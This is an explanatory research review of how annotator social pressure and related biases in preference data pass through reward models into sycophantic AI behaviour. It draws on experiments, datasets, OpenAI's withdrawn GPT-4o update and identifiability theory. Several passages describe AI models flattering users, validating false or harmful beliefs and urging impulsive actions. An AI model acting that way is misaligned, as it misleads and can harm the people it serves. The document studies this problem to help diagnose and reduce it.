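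Open instructions did not necessarily free people to give their own opinions. One worker said that vague instructions made her uncomfortable and that she would normally write to the requester for more guidelines. Requesters had previously rejected her work after explaining too little.

Some workers resisted the pressure. A man with more than four years on the platform said his standing there gave him the power to take his own view. The woman who spoke of following the rules also said she sometimes put her own values first and got in trouble for it.

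Nine interviews are too few to show how common any of this is. Workers may also have felt encouraged to sound obedient, because the interviewers were requesters who paid $15 for the session. A worker has good reason to tell a requester that she follows instructions.

Hettiachchi and colleagues also had 109 other workers label 30 tweets each, and compared their labels with those of experts. Workers who scored higher on "moral integrity", a questionnaire measure of whether people act the same in public as in private, agreed with the experts less often. The correlation was −0.55 when workers had to choose among detailed categories of hate speech. Hettiachchi and colleagues suggest that workers have to suppress their own values to match the experts, which people of high integrity find harder. But workers with higher scores also tagged more tweets as hateful, which may be a simpler explanation.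 The experts had judged 90 of the 140 tweets harmless, so tagging more tweets as hateful would lower agreement whatever the motive.

The workers who applied rules they disagreed with were answering honestly, like the annotator who favours short answers to follow the guidelines, but their labels don't record what they themselves found hateful.

### Checking an AI's suggestions

Annotators often check labels that an AI system has proposed, and they can accept a bad suggestion without any social pressure. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised experiment with 2,784 people on Prolific, a website for recruiting research participants. Each person saw ten tables from company reports, each with a figure for greenhouse gas emissions, and had to say whether each figure was right. The researchers attributed the figures to an AI but had chosen them by hand to control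 the errors.

The researchers varied three things at random. Some people who rejected a figure had to type in the right one, while others only had to mark it as wrong. The first three suggestions were either all correct or all wrong. The researchers also told half the participants that the most accurate 10% would get a £0.75 bonus.

Only the extra typing made a difference. People who had to type in the right figure rejected fewer wrong suggestions. They also rejected fewer right ones, so accuracy hardly changed, at 68% with the extra typing and 66% without. The bonus didn't make people more accurate, and three early mistakes by the "AI" didn't make them more careful afterwards.

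Attitudes to AI were a stronger predictor. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants answered a survey about AI, and those who viewed it more favourably accepted more wrong suggestions during the task. This is a correlation, since the researchers couldn't assign attitudes at random.

None of these factors is social pressure, because nobody would think less of a participant for rejecting a number. But the experiment's results could easily be mistaken for conformity. Someone who saw only a dataset of accepted suggestions couldn't tell whether the annotators were deferring to a supervisor, saving effort or trusting the machine. Beck and colleagues also warn that agreement between annotators can overstate quality when the annotators have all seen the same suggestions.

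### The missing experiment

These experiments used search results, dots, news comments, tweets and emissions tables. None gave RLHF annotators the same pairs of chatbot responses and varied who would see their choices. The experiments support the general claim that people who label data respond to other people's answers, and the interviews suggest that they also respond to whoever pays them. But the experiments don't provide a value of w, the strength of the pressure, for someone comparing two responses to a flawed business plan.

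A company that buys comparisons in weekly batches could estimate social pressure within a single batch. It could tell a random half of its annotators that a supervisor will see their names beside their choices, and have the other half answer anonymously. Both halves would compare the same praise with the same criticism. If the named annotators chose praise more often, the difference in the log-odds of choosing praise would estimate the pressure the supervisor adds. It would miss any pressure that both halves feel, such as a wish to please the company, so it would probably underestimate the total.

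### Agreement with the user

Researchers who study preference datasets mostly look for agreement with the user. In a 2023 study that much later work builds on, Sharma and colleagues found that five AI assistants of the time were sycophantic in a range of writing tasks. They also found a possible cause in the preference data. As Shapira and colleagues summarise it, people were more likely to prefer a response that fitted the user's beliefs, even after the analysis controlled for truthfulness and other qualities. The assistants are long out of date, but the explanation that models learn to agree because people reward agreement remains influential.

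In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, because it flattered people too much. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April and began restoring the previous version on Monday 28 April. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. In that post, the company attributed the problem to paying too much attention to short-term feedback.

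The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also says that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses".

OpenAI's checks before the launch did not stop the update. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, and the company trusted the users. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, the same kind of signal that had probably helped to cause the problem.

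This case is weak evidence about social pressure, though. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and it had changed several other things at once, including how the model used memory and newer data. People rating a private chat also have no colleague or supervisor watching. Most of these votes presumably came from people who sincerely liked the flattery at the time.

### Three datasets compared

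Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, compared the preference for agreement across three datasets, allowing for the fact that users are often right. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF, crowdworkers choose the more helpful response as if they had written the request themselves. Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, collects votes from real users. In Community Alignment, which was designed to study diverse values, annotators from five countries choose among four responses.

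The researchers sampled up to 50,000 examples from each dataset and kept those in which the user made at least one claim. A language model classified each claim as valid or invalid and rated each response on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. On 299 test examples, the model's labels matched the majority label of three researchers 92% of the time on whether the response agreed inappropriately.

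The margin in the table is the share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable response, minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

| Dataset | Margin, in points | Preferred response more agreeable | Less agreeable | Equally agreeable | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | 35.5% | 24.9% | 39.6% | 18,060 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | 28.4% | 19.8% | 51.8% | 12,759 |
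| Community Alignment | +1.5 | 15.8% | 14.3% | 69.8% | 32,891 |

People favour agreement, but only slightly. Excluding ties, they preferred the more agreeable response 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% of the time in Community Alignment. In log-odds, that is about 0.36 for the first two datasets and 0.10 for Community Alignment, compared with the pressure of 1.2 invented for the business plan. The direction was the same in every dataset when two other language models were used as graders. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also cite Cheng and colleagues, who found slightly more social sycophancy in preferred responses in four datasets.

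The averages conceal large differences between kinds of claim. If annotators simply liked agreement, they should favour it even when the user is wrong.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, about facts | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
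| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Contested, about the nature of AI | +11.1 | +12.1 | −3.2 |
| Unverifiable, about the user's own actions or work | +8.6 | +7.9 | −1.5 |
| Unsupported, about the user's own character | too few | too few | −7.7 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The margins for valid claims are mostly reassuring, since a response should agree with a user who is right. The trouble is in the bottom row, which covers invalid moral claims, such as a user's insistence that humiliating a colleague in public was the decent thing to do. Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable response to such claims by 23.4 points, the largest margin in the table. HH-RLHF's crowdworkers favoured it by 3.4 points, and Community Alignment's annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable one.

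Some of these figures are less certain than others. Bhattacharjee and colleagues report a margin for any group of more than 100 comparisons. With only 100, chance could move the Arena figure by about 13 points either way, but it would still be clearly positive. The −2.3 in Community Alignment would need roughly 2,000 comparisons to be clearly different from zero, and is best read as no preference.

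As the stakes of the user's claim went from low to high, the margin rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena, fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF, and stayed near zero in Community Alignment. People may want agreement most when the problem is serious and their own, whereas crowdworkers who only imagine having the problem may find it easier to choose the more critical response.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that their results weaken the simple account that annotators generally like agreement and so teach models to flatter. This seems right for the averages. When they counted only agreement that the grader considered inappropriate, preferred responses were slightly more likely to contain it in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and about equally likely in Community Alignment. But a 23.4-point margin is not small, and moral advice is one of the areas where flattery can do most harm. The researchers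 also note that even a preference for agreeing with valid claims may teach a model to associate agreement with reward more broadly.

Preference data may not be the only source of sycophancy. In the same paper, adding a description of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points across 14 models, and developers' instructions to AI judges can also contribute.

### Why people might choose agreement

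Annotators' choices alone don't show why they prefer agreement. Suppose a user makes a false claim about history, and 60% of annotators choose the response that goes along with it. The recorded preference would be the same whether many of them knew the claim was false but thought it rude to correct someone, or believed the claim themselves and so thought the agreeable response was accurate.

Which change to the task would reduce this figure depends on why annotators favor agreement. If they are being polite because others will see their choices, letting them answer privately should lower it. If they share the user's mistake, privacy won't help, but showing them a reliable source should. Some annotators may enjoy agreement or sympathize with the user, and then neither change would make much difference.

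A dataset can also favour agreement because the users in it are mostly right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' validity labels are meant to account for this, and they do so fairly well, as far as one trusts a language model to decide which moral claims are invalid.

Social pressure is at least as likely to have distorted Community Alignment as Chatbot Arena. Arena's voters are members of the public with no employer to satisfy, so their votes may be close to what they privately prefer, including flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that Community Alignment's annotators may judge with values more explicitly in mind. If so, some of them may choose the response they think a thoughtful person ought to choose, which would be social desirability bias in favour of honest correction. Community Alignment would then be the better dataset for training but the less accurate record of private preferences.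 Comparing the two datasets cannot settle which is more distorted, because their users, prompts, responses and instructions all differ.

### Judging answers to one's own prompts

Shapira and colleagues offer a more specific explanation, which they call the author-coupling conjecture. It is based on annotators' tendency to favour responses that match their own beliefs, which they call self-agreement. A person who writes a prompt containing a mistaken belief usually holds that belief, so if they also judge the responses, the one that repeats the mistake looks right to them and the correction looks wrong. Another annotator may not share the mistake. Shapira and colleagues therefore predict that reward models, and the language models trained on them, will be more sycophantic when people label responses to their own prompts than when somebody else labels them.

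The data don't test the prediction. The high margin for invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena fits it, since voters there write their own prompts, but a public that simply likes flattery would produce the same margin.

A proper test would use prompts in which people state a false belief, each with one response that agrees and one that corrects it. Researchers would randomly assign each pair of responses to the prompt's writer or to another annotator, and compare how often the two groups choose agreement. They should ask the other annotators beforehand what they believe, because some will happen to hold the same false belief. If the annotators who share the belief choose agreement as often as the writers do, the belief is enough to explain the choice. If the writers still choose it more often, they may also be defending something they have said. To test the rest of the conjecture, researchers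 would train one reward model on each group's choices and compare how the two models score agreement and correction.

The labelling would not cost much. Researchers would need about 800 comparisons in each group to tell a 59% preference for agreement from a 52% one, provided each comparison came from a different person. If outsiders who know the claim is false choose agreement as often as the authors do, self-agreement can't be the main cause, and politeness or sympathy becomes more likely.

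## How a bias shared by annotators passes into the reward and the model

Collecting more labels cancels out annotators' unrelated mistakes, but it doesn't help when social pressure pushes most annotators towards the same answer.

In the business plan example, annotators would privately choose the praise 37.8% of the time. Suppose carelessness flips 20% of their choices at random. They would then choose praise in 0.8 × 37.8% + 0.2 × 62.2% = 42.7% of the comparisons, so they would still choose criticism more often. Adding annotators makes this result more reliable. A majority of 101 careless annotators would favour praise about 7% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 almost never would.

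Once social pressure raises the share of labels favouring praise to 66.8%, adding annotators reinforces the error. A majority of 101 annotators would favour praise more than 99.9% of the time. The margin of error on the 66.8% shrinks from about 9 points with 100 labels to about 1 point with 10,000, so developers become more certain of an answer that most annotators privately reject.

Social pressure can bias the model even if it affects some annotators more than others. *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) splits each annotator's bias into the group's average and a personal deviation from it. A language model isn't given the identity of the annotator behind each judgment, so it can't reproduce the personal deviations, but it can learn the average bias and treat whatever the annotators are biased towards as a sign of quality.

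The researchers tested this with 60 simulated annotators, who compared responses signed with names that suggested a gender and a race. The annotators' biases varied, but on average favoured certain names by about 1.0 in log-odds. The researchers then trained a language model on the comparisons using direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method that needs no separate reward model. The model used favoured and unfavoured names equally often before training, and used the favoured ones 96% of the time afterwards. That is about 3.2 in log-odds, roughly three times the average bias the researchers gave the annotators.

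### Why training magnifies the bias

Shapira and colleagues explain how this kind of magnification produces sycophancy. They begin with a finished reward model and work out how optimising against it changes the language model. Let g be 1 if a response agrees with a user's false belief and 0 if it corrects the user. Let k be the strength of optimisation, which is 1/β in the notation of the first section. Training then changes the rate of agreement by

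Cov(g, e^(k·r)) / E[e^(k·r)],

where r is the reward, and the covariance and the average E are both taken over the responses that the model gave before training. Covariance measures whether two quantities tend to be high together. Agreement therefore becomes more common exactly when agreeing responses have a higher average value of e^(k·r) than correcting ones.

Because g is either 0 or 1, the same change can be written as

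p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / E[e^(k·r)].

Here p is the share of responses that agreed before training, and m₁ and m₀ are the averages of e^(k·r) over agreeing and correcting responses, respectively.

Suppose a model praises the flawed business plan 30% of the time before training. The reward model, trained on reports made under pressure, scores praise at 0.7 and criticism at 0. At k = 1, m₁ is e^0.7 ≈ 2.01 and m₀ is 1, so the overall average is 0.3 × 2.01 + 0.7 × 1 ≈ 1.30. The rate of praise rises by 0.3 × 0.7 × 1.01 / 1.30 ≈ 0.163, from 30% to 46.3%. The table compares this result with those from training on other labels.

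| Labels used to train the reward model | Score of praise minus score of criticism | Praise after training, k = 1 | Praise after training, k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private preferences | −0.5 | 20.6% | 8.7% |
| Private preferences, 20% flipped at random | −0.3 | 24.2% | 15.0% |
| Reports under social pressure | +0.7 | 46.3% | 77.8% |

Random mistakes make the training less effective, but the model still learns to praise the bad plan less often. When annotators are under social pressure, the model instead learns to praise the plan more often. At k = 3, it praises the plan even more often than the annotators did under pressure.

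The factor p(1 − p) is small when a model almost always gives the same kind of answer. A model that praised the plan 1% of the time before training would praise it 2.0% of the time at k = 1. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a model that is confident in its own knowledge whatever the user believes is largely protected. Stronger optimisation weakens this protection, and the same model would praise the plan 7.6% of the time at k = 3.

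When optimisation is weak, whether the model comes to agree more or less often depends only on the mean reward gap, which is the average score of agreeing responses minus the average score of correcting ones. Strong optimisation gives more weight to the highest scores. Suppose every agreeing response scores 1, while 90% of corrections score 0 and the other 10% are excellent and score 3. Agreeing responses then average 1 and corrections average 0.3. If the model initially agrees 30% of the time, weak optimisation (k = 0.5) raises that rate to 34.4%, but strong optimisation (k = 2) cuts it to 7.1%, because the model learns to produce the excellent corrections. Rare but very high-scoring flattery could have the opposite effect.

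### When comparisons produce a biased reward

Shapira and colleagues point out that the mean reward gap can come only from annotators' comparisons of mixed pairs, which contain one agreeing response and one correcting response. Their mixed-pair bias statistic is the average, over all mixed pairs, of the log-odds that annotators prefer the agreeing response. If the annotators' preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model and there is enough data, this statistic equals the mean reward gap.

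The statistic can be negative even when annotators prefer agreement in most mixed pairs. Suppose 90% of agreeing responses are mild and beat a correction 60% of the time, while the other 10% are so fawning that they win only 1% of the time. Annotators then choose agreement in 54.1% of mixed pairs, but the average log-odds are 0.9 × 0.41 + 0.1 × (−4.60) ≈ −0.09. The reward model therefore scores agreement slightly lower on average, because the fawning responses lower the average more than the mild ones raise it.

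The 59% preference for agreeable responses in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena is hard to interpret because it covers both users who were right and users who were wrong, and it counts a narrow win the same as a clear one. To predict sycophancy, researchers would need the log-odds for mixed pairs on prompts where the user is mistaken, which usually requires several judgments of each pair.

Real preferences may not fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Shapira and colleagues give an example with four responses in which the statistic is positive but the reward gap is negative. They also prove that this can't happen if the statistic is large enough compared with the model's errors. If all the true and predicted probabilities lie between 10% and 90%, a statistic of 0.7 guarantees a positive gap as long as the predictions are off by less than 6.3 percentage points on average.

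### Picking the best of several responses

Developers can also use a reward model without any further training of the language model. In best-of-N selection, the language model writes N responses and the user sees the one with the highest score. Shapira and colleagues show that this changes the rate of agreement by

N · Cov(g, U^(N−1)),

where U is the share of the model's responses that score no higher than the one in question. Raising U to a high power gives almost all the weight to responses near the top of the ranking.

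This formula depends only on how the responses rank, not on the size of the score gap. If every piece of praise scores above every piece of criticism, even by a tiny amount, the user sees criticism only when all N responses are critical. If the model praises the plan in 30% of its responses, the user sees praise 76% of the time when N = 4 and 99.7% when N = 16. In practice the scores of praise and criticism overlap, so the change is more gradual.

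### Tests of the theory

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement, using factual questions from benchmarks such as TruthfulQA and TriviaQA. In some prompts the user suggested a wrong answer, for instance that muscle turns into fat without exercise. In others the user challenged the model's first answer and asked whether it was sure. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored all of them with public reward models trained on human comparisons.

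Responses that agreed with the user's mistake had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. The proportion was similar across three reward models of about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters, and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. These reward models usually favoured correction, but favoured agreement often enough to matter. Some of the effect may come from style, because the instruction to support the user also produced a more encouraging tone. Companies often use much larger reward models, which may behave differently.

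The researchers then checked whether the reward gap predicted behaviour. They divided the prompts by which kind of response scored higher and ran best-of-N selection with a different language model. As N grew, the selected responses became more sycophantic on prompts where agreement received the higher reward and less sycophantic on the others. The model was also more sycophantic after RLHF than before it.

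This is good evidence that optimisation amplifies any bias in the reward. It doesn't show that annotators caused the bias, because the researchers didn't study the people whose comparisons trained the reward models.

A reward model may also exaggerate tendencies in its training data. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) made pairs of responses that differed mainly in one feature, such as length, jargon or flattery, and compared the choices of people and reward models. Across five features, people slightly preferred the response with less of the feature (an average correlation of −0.12), while a reward model preferred the one with more (+0.36). A slight tendency in the training data might explain the difference for jargon. When only one response in a training pair contained jargon, annotators had chosen it 54.4% of the time. Reward models trained on such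 data disagreed with the human majority about jargon in more than half of the test pairs.

Sycophancy was an exception, as the reward models chose agreeable responses about as often as people did. But three general-purpose language models that Bharadwaj and colleagues used as judges chose the agreeable response around 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

### When annotators see earlier answers

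People who see each other's answers can share a mistake even without social pressure. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) reviews models in which people choose in turn, seeing what earlier people chose but not why. Suppose annotators are deciding which of two responses is more accurate, and each annotator's own judgment is right 70% of the time. Ann goes first and follows her judgment. Bob sees her choice, and if his own judgment differs, the two cancel out and he tosses a coin. If Ann and Bob choose the same response, Carol does best to choose it too, even if her own judgment differs, because their choices together are stronger evidence than her one judgment.

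Everyone after Carol is in the same position. This is an information cascade, in which people sensibly ignore their own judgment, and so their choices tell later people nothing new. If each person is right with probability p, the chance that the group settles on the right answer is

p(p + 1) / [2(1 − p + p²)].

At p = 0.7 this is about 75%, barely better than one annotator working alone. A majority of 101 annotators who judged separately would be right more than 99.9% of the time.

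The result also depends on who goes first. If the first two people judge A better and the next two judge B better, everyone may settle on A, but if the same four people go in the opposite order, everyone may settle on B. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite an experiment that ran several separate online music markets in which people could see what others had downloaded. The songs' popularity rankings had little in common from one market to another. Preference data from public votes may likewise depend partly on which comments happened to get early support.

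Cascades are fragile because they rest on only a few people's judgments. One new piece of public evidence can make people use their own judgment again. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that agreement is much more robust when people punish those who disagree.

*Moral Inversion* (Gradwohl, Hillman and Spruk, 2026) adds a social payoff to a model of this kind. People choose which of two accounts of an event to endorse. They gain 1 for endorsing the true account, and an extra v for endorsing the socially favoured one, whether or not it is true. With v = 1/4, someone endorses the unfavoured account only if she is at least 62.5% sure it is true.

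In one example, the two accounts start out equally likely and nobody's private evidence supports either by more than 3 to 1. If the favoured account is false, the group settles on it 25% of the time without a social payoff and 50% of the time with a payoff of v = 1/4. When the group settles on the favoured account, the chance that it is true falls from 75% without the payoff to 64% with it.

A larger payoff doesn't always do more harm. Everyone in the model knows about the payoff, so they treat an endorsement of the favoured account as weaker evidence. With a different spread of private evidence, raising v from 3/7 to 7/13 stops a single endorsement from starting a cascade. People keep using their own evidence for longer, and a false consensus on the favoured account becomes less likely. But raising v from 3/7 to 3/4 makes it more likely.

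Standard reward learning does not account for annotators' motives. A Bradley-Terry reward model gives a vote cast to win approval the same weight as any other vote.

### Shared working conditions

Annotators who never see each other's answers may still share a bias if they work under the same conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that stressful or distressing work changes what annotators prefer, and suggest that people under sustained strain may favour responses that offer immediate emotional support and unconditional validation. Large groups of annotators often work for the same vendor, with similar schedules and material, so the strain could affect many of them at once.

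Suppose that annotators make 20% of their judgments under strain, and that strain raises the chance of choosing a validating response by 15 percentage points. The share of all judgments that favor the validating response rises by 0.2 × 15 = 3 points, however many annotators there are. If the responses were otherwise evenly matched, the reward model would score the validating one about 0.12 higher. At k = 3, the trained model's odds of giving the validating response rather than the other would be about 1.4 times what they would have been without the strain.

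Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk distinguish this from correlated answers. If 1,000 annotators work in groups of 200, and the answers within each group have a correlation of 0.1, they provide only about as much information as 48 independent annotators. The correlation makes estimates less precise but doesn't change the 3-point bias, so developers' results could be both wrong on average and much less certain than the number of annotators suggests. *JABER* (2026), which describes a method for checking label quality, notes that AI judges with similar training data or instructions also tend to make similar mistakes, so agreement between them may reflect a shared bias.

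Nobody has tested the hypothesis about strain, and the numbers above are only illustrations. Most public evidence of psychological harm concerns content moderators, who have to look at violent and abusive material, and much less covers people who compare chatbot responses. The most direct test would be to check whether annotators choose validating responses more often as their exposure to distressing material grows, but only the companies that hold annotators' records could run it.

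### Why standard checks can miss the damage

Developers commonly check a reward model by its pairwise accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which it scores the annotator's preferred response higher. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested how well this measure reveals corrupted labels. Wu randomly flipped between 0% and 50% of the labels in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, then trained reward models with 86 million and 2 billion parameters on it.

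Wu also measured the reward margin, the average difference between the scores of preferred and rejected responses. It fell by half when he flipped about 16% of the labels for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one. Accuracy was much less sensitive to flipped labels. Flipping 10% of them lowered it by only 0.9 percentage points, and the smaller model's accuracy stayed above 61% even with 30% flipped.

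Flipping the labels on the 30% of comparisons with the smallest margins almost destroyed the reward signal, while flipping the 30% with the largest margins left it mostly intact. This is worrying because social pressure most easily changes the majority answer in close comparisons.

Wu tested the effect on behaviour by using the corrupted reward models for best-of-N selection on 200 prompts, with up to 64 responses each, and judging the results with a reward model trained on the original labels. With half the labels flipped, the selected responses were no better than ones chosen at random. But the corrupted model's own scores kept rising as N grew, so a developer who looked only at those scores would have seen steady improvement. Statistical tests could detect the corruption, but they required several trained models or a reward model known to be clean, which developers usually don't have.

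Wu's flips did not push the labels towards a particular kind of response, so his experiment is about noise, not shared bias. A shared bias could be even harder to detect, because the held-out comparisons usually come from the same annotators. In the business plan example, a reward model that scores praise above criticism would match 66.8% of the held-out labels, while one that reflects the annotators' private preference for criticism would match only 33.2%. A developer who chose between them by held-out accuracy would therefore choose the biased one.

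### Which signal a model picks up

When two features of a response usually occur together, as kindness and flattery may, the data barely show which one people care about. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) considers a case where the reward depends on two features, such as truthfulness and following instructions. If the features are unrelated, half of the comparisons involve a trade-off, with one response better on the first feature and the other better on the second. If their correlation is 0.9, only about 14% do. The reward model has to learn how much each feature matters from those few comparisons, so a small number of misleading labels can have a large effect.

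Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Value Benchmark*, studied what language models infer when the data contain no trade-offs. They showed each model a series of choices by one user. For example, the user might always prefer an option that avoids harm and uses formal language to one that promotes justice and uses informal language. Caring about avoiding harm and preferring formal language would explain these choices equally well. The researchers then swapped the styles and asked the model whether the user would choose the option that avoids harm in informal language or the one that promotes justice in formal language.

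Across nine models, the prediction followed the moral value only 30% of the time, and the superficial feature the rest of the time. Every model scored below 50%. Giving the models 40 of the user's choices instead of 5 made almost no difference, and larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones. The rate varied by value, reaching 51% for tradition and 42% for universalism.

The models date from 2024 and 2025, and they learned from examples in a prompt, not from training. The test is deliberately extreme, since values and styles rarely coincide perfectly in real data. Predicting from the style isn't always a mistake, because some people do care about formality. But Ashkinaze and colleagues removed this ambiguity in another version by telling the models to follow the deeper value, and the rate at which they did so rose only to 33%. Asking the models to reason step by step, without that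 instruction, lowered the rate to 25%, apparently because they often focused on the superficial features.

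## Inferring the private preference with a model of the pressure

A developer who has only the reports from the business plan example knows that annotators favour the praise by 0.7 in log-odds. Adding a social term to the model doesn't reveal how much of that is pressure, because any values for the private preference and the social term that add up to 0.7 fit the reports equally well.

| Private preference for praise | Pressure towards praise | Log-odds in the data | Share who would choose praise in private |
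|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | +1.2 | 0.7 | 37.8% |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 | 66.8% |
| 1.9 | −1.2 | 0.7 | 87.0% |

In the bottom row, annotators love the praise but want to look tough-minded, so they choose it less often than they would like. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind only makes the estimate of 0.7 more precise.

### Why behaviour never settles the matter

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proved that this problem is general. It describes a person by a reward R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behaviour. The planner includes the person's skill, mistakes and biases, and for an annotator it would include fear of disapproval. An observer sees only the policy π, which is what the person does in each situation, and tries to work out which R and p produced it,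 where p(R) = π.

The theorem is that for any policy and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that policy. The proof is that a planner can ignore the reward and always produce that policy. An annotator who always chooses praise may love it, hate it or not care, because a planner that chooses praise regardless of what she wants is consistent with all three.

Researchers already knew of milder versions of the problem. Doubling every reward leaves the best behaviour unchanged, but this is harmless because the person's ranking of outcomes stays the same. Many rewards can also explain what a person who acts optimally does in one environment, but watching the person in more environments can narrow them down. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. Even then, the reward is not identifiable, meaning that the data and the stated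 assumptions don't fix it uniquely.

Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier result by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever a machine does, there is some reward under which its loss is at least half the maximum possible. Observing the person can't rule that reward out, because every reward is compatible with the person's behaviour.

### Why the simplest explanation is no better

Scientists often deal with this kind of ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. They then give three absurd explanations that fit any behaviour:

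- The person wants nothing at all and just happens to follow this policy.
- The person is perfectly rational, and all they want is to do exactly what they do.
- The person always does what they like least, and hates everything they do.

Each of these absurd explanations is about as simple as an explanation can be. It adds only a few lines of code to a description of the policy, and no correct explanation can be much shorter than that description, because running any correct explanation produces the policy.

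A realistic explanation is longer because it has to include how strong each bias is and when it applies. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, people changed how much they would pay for goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security number, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Nothing in the policy marks this behavior as bias, so the explanation has to add that information.

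Favoring the simplest explanation also can't distinguish a reward from its opposite. Someone who maximizes a reward behaves just like someone who minimizes its negative, and the program describing the second person is hardly longer, since it only adds two minus signs.

Part of this argument is informal, because Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that realistic explanations are complex. Their results also assume a "reasonable" programming language, since someone could invent one that expresses the realistic explanation in a single character. But they show that the obvious fixes, such as counting a program's running time or limiting only the complexity of the reward, fail.

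In the business plan example, the simplest row of the table is the one with no pressure. A developer who preferred simple explanations would choose it and wrongly conclude that annotators privately like the praise.

### Assumptions that data cannot supply

To get any further, the observer needs an assumption about what people want, or about how they fall short of getting it, that observation alone can't establish. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption. They point out that people constantly judge each other's motives and often agree, so people must already share many such assumptions.

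Standard reward learning also makes a normative assumption. It assumes there is no social pressure, so it treats any consistent tendency in the reports as something annotators want. A developer who models the pressure replaces this assumption with another that may be more plausible.

Armstrong and Mindermann give an example from poker. Alice has a full house, and Bob, who has been playing very confidently, can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens. Alice calls, which ends the hand and gives the money to the winner. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that Bob probably can't beat her. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he holds the tens. Opposite motives would lead her to make the same call.

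We could settle the question by seeing how Alice reached her decision, if we could tell which of her thoughts were about the cards and which were about Bob. Watching her play a hand where she knows Bob's cards could also help, though we would still rely on assumptions about how people pursue money and love.

In *Using lying to detect human values*, Armstrong suggests a different normative assumption, that lying about values looks like lying about facts. He argues that people's own values feel like facts to them, so both kinds of lie should produce the same grimaces and hesitations. Researchers could train an AI to detect lies on factual matters, where they can check the truth, and then apply it to what people say about their values.

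A reader of the proposal objected that people who claim values they plainly lack usually aren't lying. In the reader's experience, most of them sincerely believe that they are kind or love animals, and don't notice how often they act otherwise. A lie detector might therefore detect preference falsification, but it would miss self-deception and informational conformity. It would also be of little use on most preference data, because clicks don't record facial expressions.

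### Learning the bias from cases with known answers

Researchers can also study people's biases when they already know what those people want. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, using simulated people who moved around small grids with some squares worth reaching and others worth avoiding. Some of the simulated people planned perfectly. Others were short-sighted, gave in to nearby temptations, or misjudged the risk of slipping. Half of them also chose their moves with some randomness.

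For each kind of person, the researchers had 8,000 examples of behaviour. In one method, they gave a neural network the true rewards for 7,000 of the examples so that it could learn how the person planned, then used it to infer the rewards in the other 1,000. In another, they gave the network no true rewards but first trained it to imitate a perfect planner, which built in the assumption that people are roughly rational. The table shows how much of the maximum reward a machine earned by acting on the inferred rewards, averaged over all 12 kinds of person.

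| Method | Share of maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Assume that people are optimal | 67.0% |
| Assume that people are optimal apart from random noise | 79.7% |
| Learn the bias from cases with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learn the bias, starting from rough rationality | 86.4% |
| Learn the bias with no starting assumption | 2.6% |

The last row is what we would expect from the theorem. Without an assumption about rationality, the network could not distinguish a reward from its opposite, and its inferences were nearly useless.

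Shah and colleagues still had reservations about learning biases. When the simulated person planned perfectly, an exact planning algorithm recovered 98.1% of the reward, while the neural network that had learned from known rewards recovered 86.9%. The network's imprecision reduced the reward by more than learning the bias increased it. This may matter less today, and less for RLHF, because comparing two responses doesn't involve planning a long series of moves. But the experiment used no real people, and it assumed that a person has the same bias in similar tasks, which Shah and colleagues call a strong assumption.

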